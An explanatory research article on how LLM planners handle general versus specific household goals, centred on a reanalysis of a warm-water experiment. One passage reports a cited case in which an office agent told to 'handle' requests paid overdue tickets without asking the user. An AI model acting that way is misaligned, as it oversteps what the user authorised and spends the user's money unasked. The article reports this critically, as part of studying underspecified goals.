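# Underspecified goals and the performance of language-model planners on household tasks

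## How language models plan household tasks, and the ways a goal can be left open

In robotics, task planning means turning a goal into an ordered list of actions that a machine can carry out. Engineers long did this with search algorithms and hand-written rules about what each action requires and changes. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving part of the job to large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM planner uses such a model to turn a request in ordinary language into a sequence of actions for a robot or software agent. Much of the research takes place in simulated homes, on chores like making toast or putting groceries away. The requests are like those people make of each other, which leave out a lot of detail.

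Petruzzellis, Cornelio and Lio (2025), in *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification*, gave their planners two versions of one chore. The first, "Warm water in a cup using the microwave", is a specific goal, meaning that it names the method or object to use. The second, "Warm water in a cup", is a general goal. It fixes the result but leaves the method open, so the robot could use a stove, a kettle or the microwave. Every plan that satisfies the specific goal also satisfies the general one, yet the planners usually scored lower on the general goal.

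Petruzzellis and colleagues attribute the drop in score to "increased ambiguity in goal interpretation", because there are several ways to do the task. They may be right, but a goal can be clear even when there are several ways to reach it. The score could also drop because the planner makes worse plans when the request doesn't name an appliance, or because the scoring method rejects good plans. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what a planner does with a request and exactly what this request leaves open.

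### From a request to a list of actions

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *LOTA-BENCH*, built a deliberately plain planner as a baseline for comparing language models. It has a fixed menu of atomic actions, the smallest steps a planner can order: "find an apple", "pick up the apple", "open the fridge", "turn on the faucet". For one of their two simulators the menu has 214 entries. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contains a short introduction casting the model as a household robot, a few worked examples that pair a request with a correct list of actions, the new request, and whatever actions the planner has already chosen. The model then supplies the next action. In symbols, the planner looks for

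`s_t = argmax over s in S of p(s | i, s_1, …, s_{t−1})`

where *i* is the request, *S* is the menu and *s_t* is the action at step *t*. An action such as "pick up the apple" is several word pieces long, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the text before it. Scoring the entire menu at every step would take a lot of computing, so the planner builds the action piece by piece, each time taking the likeliest piece that can still lead to something on the menu. The finished action goes onto the end of the prompt and the loop starts again, until the model produces "done" or the plan hits a length limit. Nothing in this basic loop checks whether a step is possible. The planner relies on the model's sense of what usually comes next.

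The planner in the warm-water study has more parts. The model starts with a complete list of the objects in the kitchen and selects the ones that seem relevant to the request. Software looks these up in a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts about the kitchen, and adds their current state (open, closed, cooked), their properties, and whether they can be switched on and off. The model then writes an outline in plain English, with lines like "Pour wine into the cup", and expands each line into atomic actions such as `navigate_to_obj`, `pick_up` and `pour`.

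Since the model writes free text, its wording may not match any action the robot can perform. The software therefore converts both the model's text and the list of valid actions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for phrases with similar meanings, and picks the valid action nearest to the text. A simple rule inserts any walking steps the model left out. A validator then checks the plan symbolically and reports the first step that cannot work, and the model revises that part of the plan. Later systems divide the work in broadly the same way. *DecoVer* (2026), for example, also breaks the problem into parts and checks a language model's output with a formal action language.

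In this pipeline, the model selects relevant objects before it writes a plan, which matters when the goal is general. The microwave request already specifies the appliance, but for the general request the model has to list a microwave, a stove burner and pot, a kettle, or some mixture of them. This selection can partly determine the method before planning begins.

The warm-water study executed its plans in AI2-THOR, a simulator that *AI2-THOR* (2017) describes as a set of near photo-realistic indoor scenes where software agents can move about and handle objects. Choi and colleagues used both AI2-THOR and a second home simulator, VirtualHome. Planning research in these simulators mostly relies on abstracted actions. For example, "pick up" succeeds if the agent can see the cup and stands close enough, with no grasping or balancing involved. After each action, AI2-THOR returns the state of every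 object in the scene and whether the action worked. These experiments therefore test the choice and order of steps and show very little about how well a robot could physically carry them out.

The number of hands a robot has does affect its plans, though. Petruzzellis and colleagues print two example plans for the general request, one using a microwave and the other a stove. In the 17-step microwave plan, the robot carries the cup to the sink, fills it, leaves it there, walks to the microwave, opens the door, walks back for the cup, and puts it inside. It presumably opens the door before fetching the cup because it has only one arm. In the 18-step stove plan, the robot fetches a pot, fills it, heats it on a burner, and pours the water into the cup. The plans differ from the first action, and fetching a pot more or less commits the planner to the stove.

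### Preconditions, effects and PDDL

A plan works only if each step is possible when its turn comes. Planning researchers express this with preconditions, the facts that must hold before an action, and effects, the facts that the action makes true or false. The usual notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. Singh's introduction to robot planning explains the two files PDDL uses. The domain file lists the kinds of object and the actions, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects present, the starting state and the goal. A conventional planner takes both files and searches for a sequence of actions from the starting state to the goal.

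Switching on a microwave makes a good example, because the simulator has firm rules about it. According to AI2's *Material Properties*, part of the documentation for version 2.1.0 of AI2-THOR, a microwave cannot turn on while it is open, cannot open while it is on, and makes everything inside it hot while it runs. In PDDL one could write the switching-on like this:

```
(:action toggle-on-microwave
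  :parameters   (?m - microwave)
  :precondition (and (robot-near ?m)
                     (not (open ?m))
                     (not (on ?m)))
  :effect       (and (on ?m)
                     (forall (?x - object)
                       (when (inside ?x ?m) (hot ?x)))))
```

To turn on a microwave, the robot must be near it, the door must be shut and the microwave must be off. Afterwards the microwave is on, and any object inside it is hot. If a plan leaves the door open, it fails at this action, and a validator can identify the condition that failed. More formally, a plan *a_1, …, a_n* is a solution when the preconditions of each action *a_i* hold in the state left by the previous actions, and the last state satisfies the goal. In the warm-water study, the researchers wrote the conditions for atomic actions by hand and had the language model write them for the outline steps, which are too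 varied to define in advance.

The same notation shows how the two warm-water requests differ. A standard PDDL goal is a statement about the final state, for example that some cup contains water and is hot. "Using the microwave" is no such statement, because a cup of hot water carries no record of how it got hot. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, a benchmark for language models in simulated homes, write goals in a richer form that can require certain actions, in order, and then certain facts at the end. In that style the two requests come out roughly as

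```
general:   has-water(cup) and hot(cup)
specific:  toggle-on(microwave) then (has-water(cup) and hot(cup))
```

(A robot could technically satisfy the lower line by running the microwave empty and then using the stove. A more careful version would also require the cup to be inside the microwave.) The general goal is the specific goal with one requirement removed. Planning theory gives reasons why removing a requirement should not make a problem harder.

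### Five ways to leave a goal open

In everyday speech, people call nearly any unclear request ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses the term more narrowly, for a word or phrase with more than one meaning, and distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness, dependence on context and lack of detail. Household requests need similar distinctions, and the practical question in each case is whether a sensible human helper in the kitchen would need to ask something before starting.

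In a home with a laptop and a cat, "pick up the mouse" could refer to a computer mouse or an animal. Grammar can also create a double meaning. "Put the cup on the tray in the sink" can mean to move a cup that is on a tray into the sink, or to place a cup on a tray that is in the sink. A standard test for double meaning is whether an apparent contradiction can be true. "That mouse isn't a mouse" can be true if someone says it while pointing at a computer mouse. Helpers seldom have to ask which meaning is intended, because usually only one fits the room. When both fit, they do have to ask, because the two readings lead to different results and the speaker wants only one of them.

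"Warm" has a different problem. It is vague, meaning that it has a single meaning with borderline cases. Water at 10 °C is not warm and water at 45 °C is, but people hesitate over some temperatures in between. A helper aims for the middle of the warm range unless the water is for yeast or a baby's bottle, where a few degrees matter. The AI2-THOR simulator avoids borderline cases by classifying each object as Hot, Cold or at Room Temperature, according to its documentation, so it has no lukewarm water. The simulator iGibson 2.0 instead stores each object's temperature as a continuous number, according to the Stanford Vision and Learning Lab's *Extended States and Logic States*, so an experimenter would have to decide which temperatures count as warm.

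A word can also be general, with one meaning that covers many cases. The encyclopedia's example is "aunt", which applies to both a mother's sister and a father's sister. The word still has only one meaning, so "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction. The verb in the warm-water request is general too. If Ana heated her water on the stove and Ben used the microwave, we can still say "Ana warmed her water and Ben did too". If a word has two meanings, they can't be mixed this way. The encyclopedia cites "I saw his duck and swallow under the table and I saw hers too", which can be about two pairs of birds or two sets of movements, but not one of each. So "warm" doesn't have separate stove and microwave senses for a planner to choose between.

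General goals are common in housework, and they can often be met in many more ways than people notice. If the goal is an apple in every jar, apple 1 can go in jar 1 and apple 2 in jar 2, or the reverse, and it would be annoying for a helper to ask which. Li and colleagues took 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, a collection of simulated household activities, and calculated how many arrangements of specific objects would satisfy each goal. The average was more than 4,000 per task.

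Suppose someone tells a robot "Bring me my cup" when there are three cups on the table. The words are clear, and a robot that recognises the speaker's voice can tell who "me" is, but it still lacks the information about which cup belongs to that person. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls this underspecification and stresses that it depends on context: the same request may be complete in one setting and incomplete in another. In the paper's example, from office-style software, a user tells an agent to "handle" some requests, and the agent pays overdue tickets, though the user might have wanted to reject them or only be told about them. According to the paper, the agent should have shown the user the pending requests and asked what to do. The robot should likewise ask which cup to bring, unless it can tell from names on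 the cups.

Philosophers and engineers use the word "underspecified" differently. The encyclopedia applies it to general statements such as "I am going to visit one of my sisters". She and colleagues apply it where request and context together do not determine the action sequence the user intended. Read very literally, their definition would cover almost every request, since no one specifies which way round the table the robot should walk. Such unspecified details cause trouble only when the user cares about them. Under an outcome-based definition, a request is underspecified when, together with its context, it does not settle which of several different outcomes the user wants. "Bring me my cup" is underspecified in this sense, but a request for an apple for every jar is not.

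A goal can also be left open for a model when people would fill the gap from shared background knowledge. Given the task "serve a meal", the 2024 models that Li and colleagues tested stated the goal as having the chicken directly on the table, when it should have been on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate, and no human helper would need to ask. A model that makes this mistake has failed to infer something the speaker could fairly take for granted.

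"Make the kitchen nice" is open in another way. It is an open-ended task, meaning that it has many acceptable results and no complete test of success fixed in advance. The speaker may not have a particular result in mind and may only recognise a nice kitchen on seeing it. A helper can ask a question or two, but no single answer will fully specify the goal, so it is often better to clear the counters and see what the person says. Singh's introduction uses "Make dinner" as its example throughout, but Singh acknowledges near the end that the planners it describes do not handle the user's preferences, which are a large part of making dinner.

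An implicit instruction is a request whose intended goal the listener must infer, such as "I'm thirsty" for fetching a drink. "Can you pass the salt?" is a mild, conventional case. The listener must infer that the speaker wants something done, and what it is. Once the listener has worked out that "I'm thirsty" calls for a drink, the goal may still be general (any drink will do) or underspecified (the speaker wants the juice but has not said so).

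### What the warm-water request leaves open

The planner received the request "I want warm water in a cup." Although phrased as a wish, it states the wanted result, so the planner has little to infer. The request is general about which appliance to use, and the planner has no hidden preference to guess, partly because of the wording and partly because of how the researchers set up the task. The word "warm" covers every heating method, as the Ana and Ben sentence shows, but a speaker can use a general word and still have a preference. The encyclopedia observes that "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify cooked or raw, yet a diner who receives it raw in a restaurant will object, while a customer at the butcher's will not. Similarly, someone who dislikes microwaved water for tea could say "I want warm water in a cup" and be annoyed at the result, in which case the same request would be underspecified.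 Petruzzellis and colleagues ruled this out by allowing any available method, so their imaginary user has no preference between the stove and the microwave.

They also describe the warm-water task as open-ended, along with another of their tasks, "Set the table and serve a vegan meal". The two have little in common except that both permit more than one plan. The simulator's records can show whether a cup contains hot water. It is also fairly easy to check whether a meal is vegan, but how many places to lay, and whether a plate of lettuce counts as a meal, depend on who is coming to eat.

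The AI2-THOR kitchen rules out some methods that a person might try. Its burners take only pots, pans and kettles, so a cup cannot go straight onto the stove, and its coffee machine accepts only mugs and fills them with coffee. The planner needs information about these limits, which no answer from the user would change.

The request also doesn't specify the temperature, which cup to use if there are several, or where the cup should end up. "Warm water in a cup using the microwave" leaves out the same details, so these gaps cannot by themselves explain why planners scored lower on one version. They could matter only in combination with the free choice of method, for instance if some methods raised questions that others did not.

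Heating the water on the stove raises the question of what to do with the pot. In the printed stove plan, the water is in the cup by step 14. In the remaining four steps, the robot takes the pot to the countertop, puts it down, returns to the cup and picks it up. The robot has one arm, so it must put down the pot before it can lift the cup. The request did not require the robot to end up holding the cup, yet the researchers describe their reference plans, the human-written plans against which they compare the planner's output, as containing only essential steps. A planner that stopped after pouring would have produced warm water in a cup but omitted the last four steps of the reference plan.

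## What planning theory predicts when a goal allows more methods

Planning theorists treat a goal as a set of acceptable final states. LaValle (2020), in the planning textbook section *2.1.1 Problem Formulation*, counts a plan as successful if it ends in any of these states. The set for "warm water in a cup" can be large, because it contains every state in which a cup holds warm water, whichever cup it is and wherever it stands.

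The microwave request also restricts the method, so suppose each state also lists the appliances that have heated the water. Then "warm water in a cup using the microwave" is a set of final states too. Call it *A*, and call the matching set for the stove *B*. In a kitchen with only those two appliances, the general goal is *A* ∪ *B*, the states in *A* or *B*.

### The cheapest plan for "A or B"

Let *c(G)* be the number of actions in the shortest plan that ends in the set *G*, or infinity if no plan does. Then

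`c(A ∪ B) = min( c(A), c(B) )`

Any plan that ends in *A* also ends in *A* ∪ *B*, so the shortest plan for the general goal can't be longer than the shortest plan for *A*. The same is true for *B*, so *c(A ∪ B)* is at most the smaller of *c(A)* and *c(B)*. Conversely, the shortest plan for *A* ∪ *B* must end in a state in *A* or in *B*. It is therefore also a plan for one of the specific goals, and it can't be shorter than the shortest plan for that goal. So *c(A ∪ B)* is also at least the smaller of *c(A)* and *c(B)*, and must equal it.

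Suppose the 17-step microwave plan and the 18-step stove plan from the warm-water study are the shortest for each appliance. An optimal planner then needs 17 steps when told to use the microwave, 18 when told to use the stove, and 17 when told only to warm the water. Adding a 12-step kettle plan would reduce the minimum for the general goal to 12, while a 25-step one would leave it at 17. The proof also holds if plans are measured by minutes or electricity instead of steps.

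Both plans have hot water in the cup by step 14, so the one-step difference comes from what happens after the heating. A different rule about where objects must end up could make the stove plan the shorter one, and the optimal planner would then use the stove for the general goal.

The same result holds for goals that leave objects open, such as placing "the large, yellow ball" next to "the blue package" when several balls and packages fit those descriptions. Funkquist, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2024), in *Learning to Ground Existentially Quantified Goals*, trained a neural network to pick the objects for such goals. They graded each pick by the cost of the goal with those objects filled in, divided by the cost of the open goal. The open goal's cost equals that of its lowest-cost version, so the ratio is 1 for the best pick and higher for any worse one.

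Finding the easiest version to achieve can be hard, though. Funkquist and colleagues point out that open goals can encode difficult puzzles, such as colouring a map so that no neighbouring regions match, and that checking whether a state satisfies such a goal is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Planners usually list every combination of objects, and the list grows exponentially with the number of open choices. Planners that avoid the list get poorer estimates of their distance from the goal, and they need those estimates to guide the search. A conventional planner with a time limit could therefore fail on a general goal after succeeding on a specific one. That is unlikely to matter for warm water, where three cups and three appliances make only nine combinations.

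### From the cheapest plan to a test score

The theorem is about the cost of the best plan, while the warm-water study scored the plans that a language model actually wrote. To conclude that a general goal should not score lower, one needs several further premises:

1. Every plan that warms the water in the microwave also satisfies the general goal.
2. The best plan for the general goal is therefore at least as good as the best microwave plan.
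3. The planner understands that any method will do.
4. It finds the best plan, or one that is equally likely to work.
5. It keeps to that plan's method until the water is warm.
6. The scorer gives full marks to any plan that does what the user asked.

The first premise is true by definition, and the second follows from the theorem. The others are claims about a particular planner and test, and any of the three about the planner can be false when the planner is an LLM.

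An LLM planner writes one likely plan and doesn't search for the shortest. A person or a model writing this way can easily miss a shorter plan that a search would find. For instance, the 17-step microwave plan drops to 16 steps if the robot opens the microwave before fetching the cup, which removes one walk.

Impossible actions are a bigger problem than excess length. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) checked plans from four models against hidden PDDL descriptions of each task. Of the plans that succeeded, 83% were as short as possible. But depending on the prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was impossible at that point. A prompting method called Tree of Thoughts, which imitates search by having the model propose and grade several continuations, lowered success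 for three of the four models and used about 22 times as much text as simply asking for a plan. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, so these figures describe an older generation without long built-in reasoning. The warm-water study used even older models.

For planners like these, the useful measure is how often a plan works. If a planner writes the same hundred plans for "warm water using the microwave" and for "warm water", every plan that passes for the first goal also passes for the second, so its score on the general goal can't be lower. If the score does fall, either the shorter wording led the planner to write different plans, or the scorer treated the plans differently.

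A planner could also avoid doing worse on the general request by silently adding "using the microwave" and continuing as before. But results from Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that planners may not use such a safe option in practice. They proved that an agent acting step by step in their test environment never has to do worse than a planner that writes everything in advance, because the agent can write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The agents they tested mostly didn't do this, and the best one solved 40% of the solvable tasks, compared with 78% for the best advance planner.

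### A simple model of choosing a method

The effect of free choice is easier to see with numbers. The following model is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Suppose a planner given the general goal chooses method *m* with probability *q_m*, and a plan using that method works with probability *p_m*. Suppose also that a fraction *r* of plans mix methods and fail. Then

`success on the general goal = (1 − r) × Σ_m q_m p_m`

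| Method | Chance of choosing it (*q_m*) | Chance that it works (*p_m*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Stove | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Kettle | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.74 |

Without mixing, the planner succeeds 74% of the time on the general goal. If one plan in ten mixes methods and fails, the success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.74, or about 67%.

The planner succeeds 90% of the time when told to use the microwave and 60% when told to use the stove. Without mixing, it succeeds 74% of the time on the general goal. That is 16 points below the microwave request, so a researcher who made only that comparison might conclude that general goals are hard, but it is 14 points above the stove request. Whether the general goal looks harder or easier depends on which appliance the specific request names. Petruzzellis and colleagues named only the microwave, so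 even a reliable drop in their scores would not show whether naming the stove would reverse it.

If no plans mix methods, the success rate for the general goal is a weighted average of the methods' separate success rates, so it can't be lower than the worst method's. Mixing can push it below that. In the example, the general goal has a higher success rate than the kettle request (70%) when no plans mix methods, but a lower one when a tenth of them do. It would drop below the stove request's rate as well if more than 19% of plans failed because they mixed methods.

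The model assumes that a method works equally often whether the user names it or the planner picks it, and that the planner doesn't choose based on the state of the kitchen. A planner that used the stove only when a filled pot was already on it could do better than the average across methods, and perhaps better than any single method.

In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) gave small models logic puzzles and either let them choose a solving strategy or imposed one of four. On puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the model Phi-4 got 47.2% right with a free choice and between 45.1% and 49.0% with an imposed strategy. In the other three comparisons, free choice matched the best imposed strategy or beat it by less than half a percentage point. Because the strategies were about equally successful, free choice could do little harm, so the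 experiment is a weak test of whether models choose well when one method is much harder.

Zhang and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the models could not select the best strategy, because in 82.9% of the truth-teller puzzles at least one of Phi-4's four imposed strategies gave the right answer. That comparison is unfair because the model had only one attempt when it chose its own strategy, but four when strategies were imposed. Four independent attempts at those success rates would include a right answer about 92% of the time, even if the strategies were all the same.

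Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* Their agents could follow a fixed plan, revise the plan after each step, divide the task into subgoals, or try several plans and keep the best result. The researchers ran all four modes on every task, then asked each model which mode it would choose. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded between 56% and 92% of the time depending on the mode, and its own choices would have given 72%. The other two models' choices also landed between their worst and best modes. Choosing the best mode for each task would have beaten any single mode, but on three of the four benchmarks, repeated attempts with the best single mode came within three percentage points of that result. The models therefore lost a good deal by choosing weaker modes, but matching the mode to the task offered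 little gain over repeating the best one.

These are ways of organising work, and heating methods may behave differently. Still, the household results look like the 0.74 in the example, an average lowered by weaker choices. The agreement partly results from how Oota and colleagues calculated the result of each choice. They used the runs in which they had imposed that mode, so with this calculation they could not detect any change in *p_m* when a model picks its own method.

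Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that a model does not necessarily favour the methods it carries out best. They extracted strategies from human and model solutions to 4,895 competition problems and gave them one at a time to two compact models as guidance. Strategies that appeared often in solutions did not necessarily help the models that received them. Strategies based on similar triangles or prime factors, for example, worked more reliably when taken from human solutions, though models seldom used them unprompted. This supports keeping *q_m* and *p_m* separate, at least in mathematics.

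### Do agents keep to the plan they declare?

The fraction *r* depends on whether a planner that starts with one method finishes with it. In the warm-water system, the model expands each line of its outline with a separate call. Each call includes the actions already planned, which should help, but nothing prevents the model from switching methods. If the robot has filled a pot and the next line is "heat the water", the model might have the robot microwave the empty cup and leave the water in the pot.

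Oota and colleagues measured something close to this by having a model write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. Software checked whether the declared steps happened in order, allowing extra actions in between. On the household tasks, the three models kept the declared order in only 22% to 27% of runs. They kept to between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, between 5% and 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

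These figures can't be used as *r* in the formula, because an agent that skips a step or swaps two harmless ones has departed from its plan without changing its method. The check is also rough. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it agreed with two human annotators at 0.31 and 0.34, and the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.35. Many departures also did no harm. Qwen3.6 completed 54% of the household tasks but kept its declared order in 24% of runs, so at least 30% of its runs succeeded despite a departure.

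In the fixed-plan mode, the software carries out the agent's declared steps without revising them. Compared with the looser mode, this raised success on the household tasks from 15% to 52% for Gemma-4 and from 48% to 56% for DeepSeek-V4, but by only one point, to 55%, for Qwen3.6. Departing from the plan, or whatever else the stricter mode prevented, evidently reduced Gemma-4's success a great deal and Qwen3.6's very little.

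Coding agents show similar variety when given a plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code, and test the change. Some models followed it closely, and others skipped the reproduction step. When the researchers moved reproduction to after the code change, Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first. A household planner that usually uses a microwave might likewise return to it after being told to use the stove, so planners can mix methods even when the goal is specific. Zhang and colleagues found the same limit on instructions with Phi-4, which followed one imposed strategy in 99% of sampled answers and another in only 55%.

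Liu and colleagues also found that repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models, which suggests that some departures were lapses. Others looked sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs, where the report already contained enough to find the fault. Researchers can't distinguish a lapse from good judgement by measuring plan-keeping unless they also look at the result. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses a language model to grade agents and deliberately leaves the result out. Its instructions always count an omitted step against the agent, even if the final output is no worse. For the warm-water question, a researcher would need to record which appliance each plan starts with, whether it changes, and whether the water still gets warm.

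### Five explanations for a lower score

The simplest explanation is that the planner chooses a harder method. It makes stove plans as well as it would if told to use the stove, but these fail more often than microwave plans. This is the model with *r* = 0. Of the explanations, it most clearly predicts a reversal when the specific request names the hardest appliance.

If planners fail because they mix methods, their failed plans should contain steps from incompatible methods, such as filling a pot and putting a cup in the microwave. Mixing could also make planners score lower on the general goal than on every specific request, a result that choosing a harder method at random can't explain.

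A named appliance may also work as a hint. The word "microwave" in the request makes the planner more likely to select that appliance and include the steps that usually go with it. Without the word, even a planner that chooses the microwave may do so late or omit the step of closing the door. In the model, *p_m* would be lower when the planner chose the method than when the request named it, which experiments with reworded household requests can test. If every success rate in the example fell by 0.1, the general goal would score 0.64, so close to the 0.67 produced by mixing that the score alone would hardly distinguish mixing from the loss of the hint.

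The planner may instead guess wrong about what the user wants. If asked for warm water in a cup, it might make coffee, or take "warm" to mean less than hot and stop heating early. Such a plan could be workable and still miss the goal. Wrong guesses can explain few failures in the warm-water study, where the imaginary user accepted any heating method, but they could explain many more with a request like "Bring me my cup".

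Finally, the plans may be fine and the scoring faulty. If a scorer compared a working plan that uses the stove with a reference plan that uses the microwave, the two would differ at the first action.

| Explanation | What the low-scoring plans would look like | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harder method | One method throughout, with most failures in stove or kettle plans | Steering the planner to the easiest appliance |
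| Mixed methods | Steps from methods that don't fit together | Making the planner commit to one appliance |
| Lost hint | One method, with more errors than when the user names that appliance | Adding the planner's own choice of appliance to the request |
| Wrong guess about the user | Workable steps towards a different result | Stating the wish more fully, or letting the planner ask |
| Faulty scoring | Plans that do produce warm water in a cup | Checking the final state, whatever steps led there |

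If having more options is itself confusing, the effect would show up as a poor choice of method, a mixture of methods, or a badly executed plan, so it need not be added as a sixth explanation. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models became less accurate as the number of options grew, to as many as 640, and that prompts for more careful reasoning did not remove the decline. Those tasks had one correct option among distractors. In the kitchen, several of the appliances are correct, and the planner starts from the same list of objects whether or not the request names an appliance. An overload effect would therefore have to arise when the planner weighs one good method against another.

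The explanations can be true together, and some remedies would address more than one. Having the planner choose an appliance and then adding its name to the request would both restore the hint and discourage mixing. If that closed the gap, a researcher would still have to read the original failed plans to find out whether the missing hint or the mixing had caused it.

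## The warm-water experiment

Petruzzellis and colleagues compare the two warm-water requests in a single table in an appendix. They mainly wanted to show that their planner worked better than simpler versions of itself, and they tested it on twelve kitchen tasks, from serving wine (8 steps) to preparing an elaborate plate of food (41 steps). Ten of the twelve came from *Recover* (Cornelio and Diab, 2024), a study of how robots can notice a failed action and recover from it. Those ten already included "Warm water (in microwave)", so it seems nobody chose the microwave with this comparison in mind. Petruzzellis and colleagues kept that task as T5 and added T5bis, a copy in which the robot could use any available method.

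One of the study's main conclusions is that LLM planners do well when the goal state is well defined and struggle when the goal is open-ended. That conclusion rests largely on T5bis, a task the study's main averages leave out. Petruzzellis and colleagues presented the work in July 2025 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The preprint they posted that April has the full tables of scores and two of the plans.

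### Six versions of one planner

The researchers could switch off three parts of the planner: the plain-English outline (hierarchical planning), the retrieval of facts about relevant objects from the knowledge graph, and the validator (symbolic verification). Without the outline, the model writes the whole list of actions at once. Without retrieval, the prompt describes the entire kitchen.

With the validator on, the model can try repeatedly to correct a faulty step. In a block of five actions, for example, it gets up to ten attempts, though no block may exceed 50 steps.

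Petruzzellis and colleagues ran six combinations of these parts with two language models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, and Phi-3-mini, a much smaller open model from Microsoft. The last two columns of the table give each combination's average plan correctness over the twelve tasks, in percent. Plan correctness measures how far a plan gets before its first error.

| Version | Outline first | Validator | Retrieval | Gemini | Phi-3 |
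|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | yes | yes | yes | 94.2 | 59.7 |
| No retrieval | yes | yes | no | 85.3 | 18.6 |
| No validator | yes | no | yes | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| No outline | no | yes | yes | 30.2 | 19.9 |
| Retrieval only | no | no | yes | 23.7 | 17.7 |
| Model alone | no | no | no | 17.7 | 11.8 |

Gemini depended most on the outline, and Phi-3 did badly without either the outline or retrieval. Phi-3's trouble with the full kitchen list makes sense, because the version in the study can process only about 4,000 tokens at a time.

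Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi-3-mini both came out in the spring of 2024 and are far behind current models. According to Google's *model versions*, Google retired the last version of Gemini 1.5 Flash on 24 September 2025 and released its newest Flash model, Gemini 3.5, in May 2026. Phi-3-mini is still available, but nobody outside Google can now rerun the Gemini half of the experiment on the same model. Nobody seems to have published a repetition with newer models, so they may or may not show the same gap between the two requests.

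The prompts specified that the robot has one arm and gave an example of how to use each appliance. They also contained some short worked plans, including one for "Boil water in a pot", another task from Cornelio and Diab's list. This plan could help with either warm-water request, since both tasks begin with filling something at the sink. For the general request, it might also make the model more likely to use a pot on the stove.

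### How the researchers scored a plan

Plan correctness compares a generated plan with a reference plan:

`plan correctness = correct steps before the first error / steps in the reference plan`

If a planner makes its first mistake at step 10 of a 17-step task, it scores 9/17, or 52.94%, whatever it does afterwards. The score depends on where a plan first goes wrong, not on how many mistakes it contains. A plan whose only mistake comes at the sink could score 18%, while one whose only mistake comes when the robot reopens the microwave at the end could score 88%.

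Petruzzellis and colleagues do not penalize a plan for extra steps that do no harm. In one plan for frying an egg, the robot cracks the egg, puts it down on the countertop, places the pan on the stove, and then comes back for the egg. They treat this plan as correct, although it takes about twice as many steps as the reference plan, in which the robot puts the egg in the pan before carrying the pan to the stove. Where several orders are equally good, such as cutting the tomato before or after the lettuce, they give the plan the highest score it could get under any of those orders. Someone must still decide whether an unexpected step is harmless or is the first error, and the paper gives no rule for that.

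The study has five other metrics. Execution success measures how far a correct plan runs in the AI2-THOR simulator before something fails. It averaged about 95% rather than 100% because the simulator sometimes fails to carry out even a faultless plan. Length discrepancy is the difference in length between the generated plan and the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. The other three measure separately what share of the atomic actions, the outline, and the blocks of actions under the outline passes the validator. For the warm-water pair, the researchers report plan correctness, length discrepancy and the share of atomic actions that passed.

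For most tasks, the researchers wrote one reference plan by hand, reasoning that there was only one way to reach the goal with the fewest actions. That would not work for the general warm-water request, so they wrote a new reference for each run to match what the model seemed to intend. They compared stove plans with a stove reference and microwave plans with a microwave reference, so that a good stove plan would not lose marks just for not using the microwave.

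Writing the reference afterwards also requires judgement about what a plan was meant to do. A plan might have the robot fill a pot at the sink, leave it there, and put an empty cup in the microwave. It would score 6/18, or 33%, against the stove reference because the first six steps are right, but zero against the microwave reference because the robot fetched a pot instead of a cup. The researchers do not report using a second scorer or hiding which request each plan was for.

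This procedure could favour either request. A generous scorer might raise the general goal's score by writing a reference that follows the model's choices as far as possible, while a strict one might lower it by including steps the user never asked for. Either way, the two requests differed in scoring as well as wording, because only the microwave request had a fixed reference.

### The twelve pairs of scores

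The percentages in this table are from the preprint. Each fraction was recalculated as the number of steps out of 17 or 18 that gives the printed percentage.

| Version | Gemini, microwave | Gemini, any method | Phi-3, microwave | Phi-3, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100.00 (17/17) | 88.89 (16/18) | 29.41 (5/17) | 23.53 (4/17) |
| No retrieval | 88.24 (15/17) | 52.94 (9/17) | 11.76 (2/17) | 0.00 |
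| No validator | 29.41 (5/17) | 29.41 (5/17) | 17.65 (3/17) | 27.78 (5/18) |
| No outline | 52.94 (9/17) | 17.65 (3/17) | 17.65 (3/17) | 11.76 (2/17) |
| Retrieval only | 52.94 (9/17) | 17.65 (3/17) | 11.76 (2/17) | 11.76 (2/17) |
| Model alone | 17.65 (3/17) | 17.65 (3/17) | 11.76 (2/17) | 0.00 |

Scores were lower for the general goal in eight pairs, higher in one, and the same in three. Three Gemini versions account for about three quarters of the total gap across all twelve pairs: the one without retrieval, the one without an outline, and the one with retrieval only. In each, the first error came six steps earlier on the general goal. Phi-3's scores never differed by more than two steps within a pair, and they were so low for the microwave request that they could not fall much further.

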